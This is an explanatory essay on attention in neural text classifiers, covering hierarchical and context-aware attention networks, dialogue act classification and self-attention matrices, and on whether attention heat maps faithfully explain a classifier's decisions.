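# Context-aware self-attention over text segments, and what attention maps show about a classifier's decision

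## Segments, attention weights and faithful explanations

Text classification assigns a label to a piece of text, such as a star rating to a review or a topic to a question. Many neural classifiers split the text into segments, such as sentences or the turns of a conversation, turn each segment into a vector (a list of numbers), and add the vectors up with unequal weights. Attention is the method that produces these weights. Because each segment gets one weight, a developer can colour the text by weight to make a heat map, or attention map. Several steps in the classifier's computation can each weaken the link between a segment's weight and its effect on the label, so the darkest segment is not necessarily the reason for the label, although people often read it that way.

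In *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) used restaurant reviews rated from one to five stars. The network correctly predicted five stars for a review whose writer calls the pork belly delicious, doesn't even like scallops but found these amazing, mentions tasty cocktails, plans to return and recommends the place. A heat map of the review shows sentence weights in red and word weights in blue. "Delicious" and "amazing" stand out, while the line about cocktails is pale.

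Even this picture shows adjusted weights. Yang and colleagues multiplied each word's weight by the square root of its sentence's weight, so that words with high weights would stay visible in sentences with low ones. If a sentence has a weight of 0.04, its words appear at a fifth of their own weight, whereas multiplying by the sentence weight itself would reduce them to a twenty-fifth.

### From words to a logit

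An encoder, the part of the network that turns text into vectors, first produces a vector hᵢ for each segment i. A small scoring function then reduces each vector to a single number, the attention score:

eᵢ = u · tanh(W hᵢ + b)

Training sets the matrix W and the vectors b and u together with the rest of the network. The function tanh squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so the score is high when the transformed segment points in the same direction as u. Remy, Tixier and Vazirgiannis (2019), in *Bidirectional Context-Aware Hierarchical Attention Network for Document Understanding*, describe u, which is the same for every document, as a "super-word" that holds, on average, the ideal mix of topics.

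A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

If two segments have scores of 2 and 1, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 10.11, so the attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same weights, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores. If a third segment with a score of 2 is added, the weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The first segment loses more than a third of its weight although nothing in it has changed. Because the weights always add up to 1, some segments receive weight even when no sentence in the document bears on the label.

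Attention pooling then replaces the many vectors by one weighted sum, v = Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ. In the simplest design the classifier computes from v a logit for each class c, its raw output before a second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With a class vector w_c and a constant b_c, the logit is w_c · v + b_c. Writing out v gives

logit_c = Σᵢ αᵢ (w_c · hᵢ) + b_c

so each segment adds its weight times a second number, w_c · hᵢ, which the heat map leaves out. Suppose that this number is 0.5 for the segment with weight 0.73 and 3 for the segment with weight 0.27. The heavier segment adds 0.37 to the logit and the lighter one adds 0.81. The second number can also be negative, in which case a high weight counts against the class. And since the final probabilities depend only on differences between logits, a segment that raises all of them equally has no effect on the label, whatever its weight.

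### Words inside sentences, sentences inside documents

The Hierarchical Attention Network of Yang and colleagues, usually shortened to HAN, runs this computation twice. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary along, passes over the words of one sentence in both directions. It gives each word a vector of 100 numbers that also holds information about the words around it. Scores, softmax and weighted sum turn these into one sentence vector. A second recurrent network passes over the sentence vectors, again in both directions, and a second set of parameters, marked here with a prime, does for sentences what the first did for words:

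words: eᵢₜ = u · tanh(W hᵢₜ + b), sᵢ = Σₜ αᵢₜ hᵢₜ

sentences: eᵢ = u′ · tanh(W′ hᵢ + b′), v = Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ

Here t counts the words of sentence i, and hᵢ is what the second recurrent network makes of the sentence vector sᵢ. That intermediate step matters for the heat map. The weight αᵢ multiplies hᵢ, and hᵢ already contains something of the neighbouring sentences, so a dark third line does not mean that the information came from the third line alone. The word weights have the opposite limitation: the network computes them without any access to other sentences. Remy and colleagues changed this by adding a context vector, a summary of the neighbouring sentences, to the word scores. (Yang and colleagues use the same term for u, which has nothing to do with neighbours.)

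Yang and colleagues compared HAN with a version that uses averaging to give all words and all sentences equal weight. Attention improved accuracy on all six datasets, by between 0.6 and 1.6 percentage points. On film reviews with ten possible ratings, averaging reached 47.8% and attention 49.4%, against 45.3% for the best earlier network. On questions sorted into ten topics, averaging scored 75.2% and attention 75.8%. A network can therefore do these tasks nearly as well with equal weights, though the comparison does not show what HAN itself would output if someone made its weights equal after training.

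The weights do vary with context. In one-star reviews, the word "good" mostly received low weights, and its weights rose with the rating, while "bad" showed the reverse pattern. Yang and colleagues took this as confirmation that the network captures how important a word is in its context. The correlation they measured between weights and ratings rules out a fixed weight for each word, but it doesn't show how much the prediction depended on either word.

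### One text, several maps

A single weighted sum has to serve every aspect of a text at once. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*, gave their network several. They stacked the vectors of the n words into a matrix H and replaced the vector u by a matrix with r rows:

A = softmax(W₂ tanh(W₁ Hᵀ)), M = A H

The softmax runs along each row, so A holds r sets of weights over the same n words, and M holds r weighted sums. In most of the experiments r was 30. All 30 rows could put their weight on the same words, so training also minimised a penalty, the sum of the squared entries of A Aᵀ − I, where I is the identity matrix. The penalty falls when different rows weight different words and each row concentrates its weight on a few words.

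Lin and colleagues drew one heat map per row of attention weights, and a single map that sums the 30 rows and rescales the total to one. In one example, the network had to predict the age of a tweet's author. Without the penalty in training, the summed map was darkest on the word "it", and with the penalty it was darkest on "mail-replies spam". Accuracy on that task differed little, at 79.27% without the penalty and 80.45% with it. The summed map is harder to interpret than the row maps because the classifier has separate parameters for each row of M, followed by a non-linear layer. A weight of 0.2 can therefore have quite different effects in different rows, and adding the rows hides this.

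The term "attention map" also refers to a square matrix of weights. Drawing attention as a matrix goes back to machine translation. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced the sequence of score, softmax and weighted sum. The paper's network computed a new set of weights over the English words for every French word it produced. Each row of the map belongs to one French word, and in the rows for "zone économique européenne" the weight moves ahead to "Area", then back through "Economic" to "European". A classifier produces no words, so it has no such rows, and a trained vector like u takes the place of the word being produced.

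In the transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced and that modern language models use, the rows come back in another form. Every item of the text receives its own set of weights over all items of the same text:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q and K are query and key vectors of dimension d, and their dot products serve as scores. The rows of V are the value vectors that the weights multiply. This is self-attention in the usual sense because the input sequence itself generates the square matrix of weights, as *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) explains. HAN and the network of Lin and colleagues also compute their weights from the text they weight. Lin and colleagues also call theirs self-attention, which is one source of the confusion between the two kinds of map.

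| Network | Weights for one text | What one row produces |
|---|---|---|
| Bahdanau and colleagues | output words × source words | a summary for one word of the translation |
| Yang and colleagues | one vector per sentence, and one for the document | the sentence vector or the document vector |
| Lin and colleagues | r × n | one of r summaries of the text |
| Vaswani and colleagues | n × n, for every head in every layer | a new vector for one item |

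A pooling weight is applied one step before the classifier. An entry in the square matrix measures how much of item j went into the new vector of item i, and its effect on the label depends on what later layers do with item i. The encoder of Vaswani and colleagues has six layers, each with eight heads, which are attention computations that run in parallel. For a text of 100 items, it produces 48 matrices containing 480,000 weights, while attention pooling with a single vector u produces only 100. Each layer also adds its input back to its output, so an item's own vector is carried forward regardless of the weight it received.

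### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities of an explanation that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The judge will be misled about how the model reached its forecast.

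A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps, and their decisions would improve, yet the highlighted words would not reflect how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude human judgement from any evaluation of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matches the model would not need the explanation.

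Most of the early praise for attention maps concerns plausibility, or how well the maps match what a human reader would mark. Lin and colleagues apply this standard when they report that their network captures the key factors in short reviews and misses some in long ones. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, trained sentence weights on human markings. Their documents included reports of clinical trials, about 300 sentences long, in which annotators had marked the few sentences that supported a judgement about the trial's reliability. The network weighted each sentence by its estimated probability of being such a sentence, and the paper concludes that the top sentences are "by construction" the ones the model relied on most. The construction guarantees that those sentences have the largest weights, but it does not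 fix the vectors that the weights multiply. The network was also trained to agree with the annotators, so that agreement is not independent evidence for the paper's conclusion. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that any claim that a model is interpretable by design still has to be tested, and they name attention as a case where tests had cast doubt on such a claim.

Testing whether a heat map is faithful requires some idea of what a faithful one would look like. Jacovi and Goldberg report, without endorsing it, the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Independence easily fails in language. In "not good", neither word's contribution can be stated without the other. They also argue that no method can be strictly faithful. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so a critic can always find an input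 on which the two differ. They therefore proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which models and tasks, or for which kinds of input, an explanation is faithful enough to use. They left open how to measure the degree.

Researchers still use these terms. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) cites a comparison of explanation formats for large language models in which faithfulness varied strongly with the explanation, the model and the task, largely as one would expect on the graded view. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) applies the distinction to legal texts and measures faithfulness by hiding the words that an explanation ranks highest and tracking how the prediction changes. This erasure test is only a proxy for faithfulness as defined, because it can show that a word mattered without showing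 how.

### What a heat map may claim

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, observed that papers often leave unclear what attention is supposed to explain. In a classifier, it could be meant to explain at least three things, each of which requires different evidence.

A heat map can be read as showing where the model took information from. For pooling weights, this reading follows from the formula and needs no experiment, because a weight of 0.5 on the third sentence means that the vector at the third position is multiplied by 0.5 before the vectors are summed. But the weights describe only one step in the computation, and Bastings and Filippova stress that the vectors at that step may already contain information from other parts of the input.

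An attention map may be presented as showing what changed the output, meaning that the prediction would have been different without the darkly shaded segment. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) holds that inspecting weights without intervening cannot establish this kind of causality. Establishing it requires removing or altering the segment, or calculating its effect through the whole network. Bastings and Filippova further distinguish sensitivity (how much a change in the input would change the output) from saliency (how much the actual input contributed). If the output is 3x, its sensitivity to x is always 3, but when x is 0 the input contributes nothing. They see no reason to prefer attention to methods that compute saliency directly when a developer wants to know which words mattered most to a prediction.

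Or it may be meant to show why the model decided as it did. The reviewer's remark about not liking scallops could pass for criticism on its own, but Yang and colleagues write that the network considers the context, figures out that the review is positive and chooses to ignore the remark. The low weight shows only that the remark's vector was given little weight in the sum. An erasure test could show whether the remark influenced the five-star prediction, but they did not run one. Their claim that the network ignored the remark because it had recognised a positive review goes further still, since the weight would be just as low if u simply produced higher weights for vectors with strong sentiment words in them. Even an exact list of how much each word contributed would not decide between these explanations. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge this limit in the saliency methods they recommend,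 writing that a set of scores, one per word, is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

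## Letting neighbouring segments change the scores

The Hierarchical Attention Network (HAN) computes the word weights in each sentence without using the other sentences, which would be a handicap in conversation. "Yeah" is an answer if the previous speaker asked a question, but otherwise it often only signals that the listener is following. Two classifiers from 2019 therefore add a context vector to the formula for the attention score. In both, this vector affects the scores of words within a segment, not the scores of whole segments. A heat map of these weights shows which words of an utterance or sentence went into its vector, but not which utterances or sentences mattered to the decision.

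### Utterances in a conversation

In *Dialogue Act Classification with Context-Aware Self-Attention*, Raheja and Tetreault (2019) labelled each utterance in a conversation by its function, such as question, statement or backchannel (a short sign of listening, like "uh-huh").

Each word starts as a vector that joins two pre-trained word vectors with 50 numbers computed from the word's characters. A recurrent network passes over the n words of utterance i in both directions, and its states form the matrix Hᵢ, with one row per word. A second recurrent network passes over the utterances. Its forward state after the previous utterance, gᵢ₋₁, summarises the conversation so far and serves as the context vector. The backward state could not serve, because it depends on utterance i, whose vector the model has yet to compute. The word weights then follow from

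Sᵢ = W₂ tanh(W₁ Hᵢᵀ + W₃ gᵢ₋₁ + b)

Aᵢ = softmax(Sᵢ), Mᵢ = Aᵢ Hᵢ

This is the formula of Lin and colleagues with two added terms, W₃ gᵢ₋₁ and the constant b. The matrix W₁ Hᵢᵀ has one column per word. W₃ turns the context gᵢ₋₁ into a vector of the same height, which the model adds to every column. W₂ again produces r sets of word weights, and a fully connected layer turns the r weighted sums in Mᵢ into one utterance vector. The second recurrent network takes that vector as input, and its new forward state becomes the context for utterance i + 1.

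The forward and backward states of the second network then go to a conditional random field, a layer that scores whole sequences of labels instead of choosing each label separately. It can learn, for example, that a statement often follows a question.

Earlier utterances can thus affect a label through the word weights, the state of the conversation-level network and the neighbouring labels. The word weights can carry only limited information about context, because the context vector changes how much each word state counts, not the states themselves. Every row of Mᵢ is still a weighted average of the utterance's own word states. In a one-word utterance, the word has a weight of 1 in any context. If a model labels a lone "yeah" differently after a question than after a story, the context must have affected the label by another route, which a heat map of the word weights cannot show.

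### Sentences in a document

Remy and colleagues made the corresponding change to HAN and called the result CAHAN, for context-aware HAN. The score of word t in sentence i becomes

eᵢₜ = u · tanh(W hᵢₜ + W_c cᵢ + b)

They tried three ways of computing the context vector cᵢ: summing the vectors of all preceding sentences, averaging them, and taking the state of the recurrent document-level network after the preceding sentence. Raheja and Tetreault obtain gᵢ₋₁ in the third way. The sum and the average start from a vector of zeros because the first sentence has nothing before it.

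The summed version came from an idea in machine translation and summarisation, where a "coverage vector" records how much attention each source word has already received so that the network does not translate or summarise the same material twice. A document's sentences share no such list of source words, so Remy and colleagues summed sentence vectors instead. They wanted later sentences to supply information that earlier ones had not.

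CAHAN can also process text in both directions. A forward pass uses the preceding sentences as context and a backward pass uses the following ones, each with its own attention parameters. Every sentence then has two vectors, which go to the forward and backward halves of the document-level network, and every word has two attention weights. A heat map with one colour per word must omit one of these weights or merge them.

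A further option is a gate, which controls how much the context counts:

λ = σ(W_λ₁ hᵢₜ + W_λ₂ cᵢ + b_λ)

eᵢₜ = u · tanh((1 − λ) W hᵢₜ + λ W_c cᵢ + b)

The function σ keeps every entry of λ between 0 and 1, and λ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. As λ goes from 0 to 1, influence on the score shifts from the word's own vector to the context. Remy and colleagues reasoned that context should matter little at the start of a document and a lot near the end, where much of a sentence may be repetition.

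CAHAN weights whole sentences with the same formula as HAN, which has no context term. The weights can still differ from HAN's because the network computes them from sentence vectors, which the new word weights change.

A related model reverses this arrangement by using the current utterance as context for its neighbours. Shang, Tixier and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-based Self-attentive Learning of Abstractive Communities for Spoken Language Understanding*, grouped meeting utterances that a single summary sentence could cover. When their network weights the words of a neighbouring utterance, it adds the summed word vectors of the current utterance inside the tanh. It then places one summary of the preceding utterances before the current utterance and one summary of the following utterances after it, as if they were two extra words. These summaries receive their own weights, and the recurrent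 network carries their content into the states of the real words. Neighbours can therefore change the vectors as well as the weights, whereas within a sentence of CAHAN they can change only the weights.

### Why the context term does not cancel

In the formulas without a gate, the context term is the same for every word of the segment. Without the tanh, the score of word t would be

eᵢₜ = u · W hᵢₜ + u · W_c cᵢ + u · b

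Only the first part differs between words. The other two cancel in the softmax, so even a large context vector would not change any weight.

The same cancellation occurs in transformers. Each key vector contains a constant vector, the key bias, which adds the same number to all of a query's scores. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, replaced the key biases of a trained sentiment classifier with random numbers between −5 and 5, and its accuracy stayed at 96.44%. The query bias adds a different number for each key, and randomising it lowered accuracy to 70.07%. Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026), in *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, deliberately use a term that does not cancel. Their image classifiers compute a number from each item's vector and add it to every score for that item. Adding b to a score multiplies the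 item's weight before normalisation by exp(b), so an item with a large number gains weight for every query.

In CAHAN and in Raheja and Tetreault's model, the context term can change the attention weights because it is added before the tanh is applied. In a two-dimensional example with u = (1, 1), W the identity matrix and b = 0, the phrase "terrible value", treated as one item, has the vector (2, 0), and "seafood" has (0, 1). The table shows how different context terms W_c c change the scores and weights.

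| Context term | Score, "terrible value" | Score, "seafood" | Weight, "terrible value" | Weight, "seafood" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| (3, 0) | 1.00 | 1.76 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| (3, 3) | 1.99 | 1.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without context, "terrible value" leads by 0.96 in the first dimension and "seafood" leads by 0.76 in the second. Adding the context term (3, 0) raises the first entries from 2 and 0 to 5 and 3. The tanh is almost flat there, with values of 0.9999 and 0.9951, so the lead of "terrible value" shrinks to about 0.005. "Seafood" keeps its lead in the second dimension and now has the larger weight. The weight of "terrible value" falls from 0.55 to 0.32, even though its score rises slightly.

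If the term (3, 0) comes from an earlier sentence that also contained "terrible value", the network works as Remy and colleagues hoped. The context saturates the dimension that the earlier sentence already covered, so words that score through other dimensions stand out. But the formula does not favour this outcome. With other values in W_c, the same sentence could produce the term (−1, 0), which centres the two first entries on the steep part of the tanh. This raises the weight of "terrible value" to 0.68, so repetition would attract weight. Training determines which of these happens, and it rewards only correct labels. Remy and colleagues mention an extra training term for coverage or redundancy as future work.

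As the last row of the table shows, a context term that is large in every dimension pushes all words into the flat part of the tanh, and the weights become nearly equal whatever the words are. A sum of sentence vectors tends to grow as the document goes on, and Remy and colleagues suspected that this growth disturbs the weights in late sentences. That could explain why averaging gave slightly better accuracy than summing on all three of their datasets in the left-to-right setting.

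At least in the versions without a gate, the context can change the order of two words only if each word is ahead of the other in some dimension, as in the example. Tanh is an increasing function, so adding the same number to two entries can shrink or stretch the difference between them but cannot reverse its sign.

The position of the tanh matters as much as its presence. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, examined a popular network for graphs in which each node weights its neighbours. Its scoring function reduces the node and the neighbour to one number each, adds the two numbers and only then applies a non-linear function. Because that function always rises, a larger sum always gives a larger score, and a neighbour that ranks first for one node ranks first for all. The node can only make the distribution sharper or flatter. On an artificial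 task in which each node had to look up a different neighbour, a single set of weights of this kind could not fit even the training data. Applying the non-linear function before the final product with the trained vector solved the task. Raheja and Tetreault's model and CAHAN already use this order.

CAHAN's gate also prevents the cancellation, because λ depends on the word. Suppose there is no tanh, the context term is (3, 0), and every entry of λ is 0.2 for "terrible value" and 0.6 for "seafood". The context then adds 0.6 to the first score and 1.8 to the second. The words' own contributions shrink to 1.6 and 0.4, so both scores are 2.2 and both weights are 0.5. Without the tanh or the gate, the weights would be 0.73 and 0.27 in any context.

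### What context did for accuracy

Raheja and Tetreault tested their model on Switchboard, a corpus of telephone conversations with 43 labels, and on MRDA, a corpus of meetings with five. The context vector raised accuracy from 81.1% to 82.9% on Switchboard and from 88.6% to 91.1% on MRDA. These are averages over ten training runs, with no measure of how much the runs varied. On Switchboard, the gain means about 90 more correct labels among roughly 5,000 test utterances. A version with only one set of word weights per utterance improved by similar amounts, from 80.1% to 81.8% and from 87.7% to 89.2%.

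Both models in each comparison kept the conversation-level network and the conditional random field, so the gain was in addition to any from the context these already supplied. The figures were strong for 2019, when the best earlier results were 81.3% and 91.7%, and human annotators agreed on 84.0% of Switchboard labels. By 2021, *What Helps Transformers Recognize Conversational Structure?* (Żelasko, Pappagari and Dehak) could cite higher results of 85% and 92.2%, both from other recurrent networks with attention. The paper also tested transformers that had to find where each dialogue act ends as well as label it. These experiments confirmed that a wider stretch of conversation helps to tell many labels apart, especially rare ones.

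CAHAN's gains were smaller. Remy and colleagues used Amazon and Yelp reviews with five possible ratings and Yahoo questions on ten topics. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of HAN and six of their nine versions.

| Version | Amazon | Yelp | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAN, no context vector | 63.53 | 66.55 | 74.83 |
| Left to right, summed | 63.43 | 66.05 | 74.63 |
| Left to right, summed, with gate | 63.70 | 66.50 | 74.64 |
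| Left to right, averaged | 63.50 | 66.25 | 74.78 |
| Both directions, summed | 63.99 | 66.78 | 75.03 |
| Both directions, summed, with gate | 63.95 | 67.02 | 74.98 |
| Both directions, recurrent | 63.17 | 63.35 | 74.46 |

The summed version that reads in both directions gained between 0.2 and 0.5 points. Most left-to-right results fell below HAN, and the recurrent version was worse on every dataset, by more than three points on Yelp.

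This pattern makes it hard to credit the context vector with the gain. The left-to-right summed version without a gate adds only the context term to HAN, and it lost accuracy on all three datasets. Reading in both directions also gives each sentence a second attention mechanism and a second vector. A network with these additions but no context vector would have separated their effect from that of the context vector, but Remy and colleagues did not report one. They also used the loss on the test set to decide when to stop training. This can inflate every score in the table, and not necessarily by the same amount, which matters when the margins are fractions of a point.

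Remy and colleagues had expected the recurrent version to do well, because Raheja and Tetreault had succeeded with an equivalent one. They suggest that utterances in a dialogue follow one another in time, so the most recent ones matter most, whereas in a review a distant sentence can be as relevant as the previous one. It may matter more that a dialogue act is the function of one utterance and often depends on what came just before, while a star rating belongs to the whole review. Remy and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they explain their modest margins. Their documents averaged six to nine sentences, and one clear phrase such as "will never come back" can be enough to predict a rating, so they suspect that CAHAN did not learn to use its context fully.

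Context can also improve a classifier without context-aware word weights. In *Causal Emotion Recognition in Conversation*, Jeong and Nyamathi (2026) predicted the emotion of utterances in acted two-person dialogues. They averaged the vectors within each utterance with equal weights and fed the results to a recurrent network. Adding the ten preceding turns raised the weighted F1 score from 64.9 to 79.4 over ten runs. This score combines precision and recall and weights each emotion by its frequency. Replacing the equal weights with fixed weights that favoured the start or end of an utterance made no reliable difference. Across the context lengths they tried, sad utterances gained most, about 22 points, and Jeong and Nyamathi suggest that these are often understated replies such as "yeah" or "I guess". Reweighting the words in such short replies could achieve little. On a second corpus, from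 the television series *Friends*, earlier turns brought no gain, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the dialogues.

### Repeated phrases

Remy and colleagues illustrated CAHAN with two synthetic documents. In the first, a restaurant review, every sentence begins with "terrible value" and then adds a different detail: it is not a seafood place, the writer had scallops and mussels, the portion was small, there was no salad or bread, the shellfish had just been defrosted. HAN gives most of the word weight to "terrible value" each time, while CAHAN soon shifts weight to words such as "seafood", "scallops" and "appetizer". From HAN to CAHAN, the weight of the last sentence also falls from 0.22 to 0.10 and that of the second rises from 0.16 to 0.25, while the first sentence keeps almost half.

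The second document repeats one sentence several times. HAN produces the same sentence vector for every copy, while CAHAN puts weight on different words in different copies, including "reasonably priced" and "arrived late". CAHAN predicts a positive rating and HAN a very positive one. Remy and colleagues consider the milder rating more accurate.

The copies contain the same words in the same order, so their word states are identical, and within CAHAN only the context vector can make the attention weights differ from one copy to the next. The example does not establish that these differences caused the milder rating, because HAN and CAHAN were trained separately. Although they started with the same initial parameters, every parameter may have ended up different.

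An attractive map also does not show that the highlighted words mattered. Remy and colleagues wrote the first review to contain the redundancy their model was meant to handle, and they judged the result by whether the weights covered the topics. Covering many topics is useful in a summary, but for a star rating, "terrible value" is probably the best evidence in the review, and it is not obvious that a classifier should shift attention to "scallops". The example map is plausible for a reader who wants coverage, but two chosen documents do not show how often such maps occur.

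A reader's sense of which words matter is an even weaker guide in conversation. In *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification*, Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam (2026) deleted "um", "uh" and "erm" from a 12-label version of MRDA and retrained six classifiers without them. The F1 score, averaged equally over the labels, fell by 0.015 to 0.039 for all six. A heat map that is dark on "um" would look wrong to most people, yet the word carries information about the label. Because the classifiers were retrained, the experiment measures how much these words can help classification, but not how much any particular model used them.

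Accuracy gains don't show that a heat map is faithful either, because accuracy measures the labels over a whole test set, whereas a faithful map has to reflect how the model reached one particular label. Context-aware weights can even raise accuracy while making the map more misleading. Suppose that, during training, Raheja and Tetreault's model learns to shift weight to the final word of an utterance whenever the previous utterance was a question. This changes the utterance vector in a regular way, which the next layer can use to recognise answers. Accuracy improves and the final word appears dark on the map, but the weight on that word only passes on information from the previous utterance.

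One could test how much the context-aware weights matter in a single trained network by replacing the context vector with zeros in the score formula alone. The conversation-level network and the label sequence would stay in place, so any change in the predicted label would originate in the altered word weights. Neither Raheja and Tetreault nor Remy and colleagues report such a test.

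## Letting segments attend to one another

In CAHAN and in Raheja and Tetreault's model, the context vector changes the weight of each word in a segment, but the attention step still averages only that segment's word states. Other classifiers replace each segment's vector with a weighted sum of several segments' vectors, which adds information from neighbouring segments. Because each weight belongs to a pair of segments, the attention map is a matrix.

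### Borrowing from the nearest segments

Liu, Wiesner and colleagues (2018), in *Low-Resource Contextual Topic Identification on Speech*, assigned topics such as "shelter", "evacuation" and "urgent rescue" to segments of audio recordings, each about a minute long. A speech recogniser turned a segment into words, a translation table turned the words into English, and the word counts formed the segment vector xᵢ, which at this stage contains no information from other segments.

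To classify segment i, the model scores every segment j in a small window, which contains segment i and its one or two nearest neighbours on each side:

eᵢⱼ = w · φ(W₁ xᵢ + W₂ xⱼ + b₁) + b₂

The function φ is non-linear, like the tanh in CAHAN, and the segment being classified takes the place of CAHAN's context vector. A softmax over the window gives the weights αᵢⱼ, and the weighted sum cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ replaces xᵢ. One or two hidden layers then compute the topics from cᵢ.

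In a recording about wildfires in Tennessee, two consecutive segments describe destroyed homes, and both have the label "shelter". Attention between them could supply words that the speech recogniser missed in either one. But a segment about an unknown number of missing people has no topic label, although its neighbours are labelled "shelter" and "urgent rescue". Attending to those neighbours would add misleading words.

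To limit such damage, Liu and colleagues multiplied exp(eᵢⱼ) by a factor that is 1 for the segment itself and between 0 and 1 for its neighbours, depending on their distance. If three segments have equal scores and the factor for both neighbours is 0.5, the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 instead of one third each.

They measured average precision, on which a perfect classifier scores 1. The mean over four languages was 0.455 without neighbours, 0.478 with one neighbour on each side, and 0.482 when the distance factor was added. A recurrent network over the segments scored 0.453. In Tigrinya, where about 72% of the segments had no topic, using neighbours without the distance factor lowered the score from 0.451 to 0.407, and adding the factor raised it to 0.455. In Russian and Oromo, the factor removed part of the gain from using neighbours. Neighbours therefore helped most where they were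 likely to share a topic.

The weights in this model are unusually easy to interpret because each xⱼ describes segment j alone. If αᵢⱼ is 0.3, then 30% of the mixture cᵢ comes from xⱼ. But later hidden layers can respond strongly to a small part of the mixture, so the weight does not measure segment j's effect on the topic.

### Queries, keys and values

Liu and colleagues also tried the dot-product attention of transformers, which did not improve their results, possibly because they had little training data. This form of attention makes three vectors from each segment vector hᵢ, using three trained matrices:

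qᵢ = W_Q hᵢ, kᵢ = W_K hᵢ, vᵢ = W_V hᵢ

The query qᵢ helps determine which segments go into the new vector of segment i. The key kᵢ helps determine how much segment i contributes to the new vectors of all segments, and the value vector vᵢ is what it contributes:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Segment i "attends to" segment j if αᵢⱼ is high. Dividing the dot products by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query, keeps the scores from growing with d. If the entries are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, dot products of vectors with 64 entries typically have a size of about 8. A gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight nearly 3,000 times the other. Small changes in the scores then hardly affect the output, which slows training. Dividing by √64 reduces the gap to 1 and the ratio to 2.7.

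Take a conversation of three turns, "Is the kitchen open?", "Yeah" and "A table for two, please", with d = 4. Suppose that their keys are (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0), and that the query of "Yeah" is (2, 1, 0, 0). The dot products are 4, 0 and 2, division by √4 gives 2, 0 and 1, and the softmax gives 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. With the queries (1, 0, 0, 0) for the question and (1, 1, 0, 0) for the request, the full matrix is:

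| New vector of | "Is the kitchen open?" | "Yeah" | "A table for two, please" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the kitchen open?" | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| "Yeah" | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| "A table for two, please" | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Each row gives the weights of the value vectors that make up one new vector, and these weights add up to 1. The row for "Yeah" shows that the new vector at that position consists mostly of the question's value vector. It does not measure how important "Yeah" is. Each column gives the weight of one turn's value vector in each of the new vectors, and these weights need not add up to 1. The question's column adds up to about 1.66 and that of "Yeah" to 0.46. The matrix is not symmetric, because queries and keys come from different matrices. The question has a weight of 0.67 in the row for "Yeah", while "Yeah" has only 0.21 in the row for the question.

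Which rows matter depends on how the classifier uses the new vectors. If it averages all three, the rows count equally, and the question receives just over half of the total weight. If it uses only the new vector of the last turn, only the bottom row counts, and the question and the request each have a weight of 0.42. If it applies attention pooling, the pooling weights multiply vectors that already mix several turns.

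### Adding context to queries and keys

In ordinary dot-product attention, the score for two items depends only on their own two vectors and on matrices that are the same for every text. Yang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Context-Aware Self-Attention Networks*, who are a different group from the one behind HAN, added a context vector c to both sides of the comparison:

q̂ᵢ = (1 − λᵢ) qᵢ + λᵢ U_Q cᵢ

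k̂ⱼ = (1 − μⱼ) kⱼ + μⱼ U_K cⱼ

The gates λᵢ and μⱼ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each item. The added context doesn't alter the value vectors, so within a layer it can change only the attention weights. Yang, Li and colleagues tried a global context, which is the average of all vectors in the layer, and a deep context, which joins an item's vectors from all lower layers. They also combined the two, using averages from several layers.

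Their items were words or parts of words, and their task was translation. They measured quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. From English to German, using global context in the encoder raised the score from 27.31 to 27.96 and added 3 million parameters to the network's 88 million. Combining global and deep context raised the score to 28.26, with 19 million extra parameters. The network's larger size could explain some of the larger gain, but it is a less likely explanation for the smaller one.

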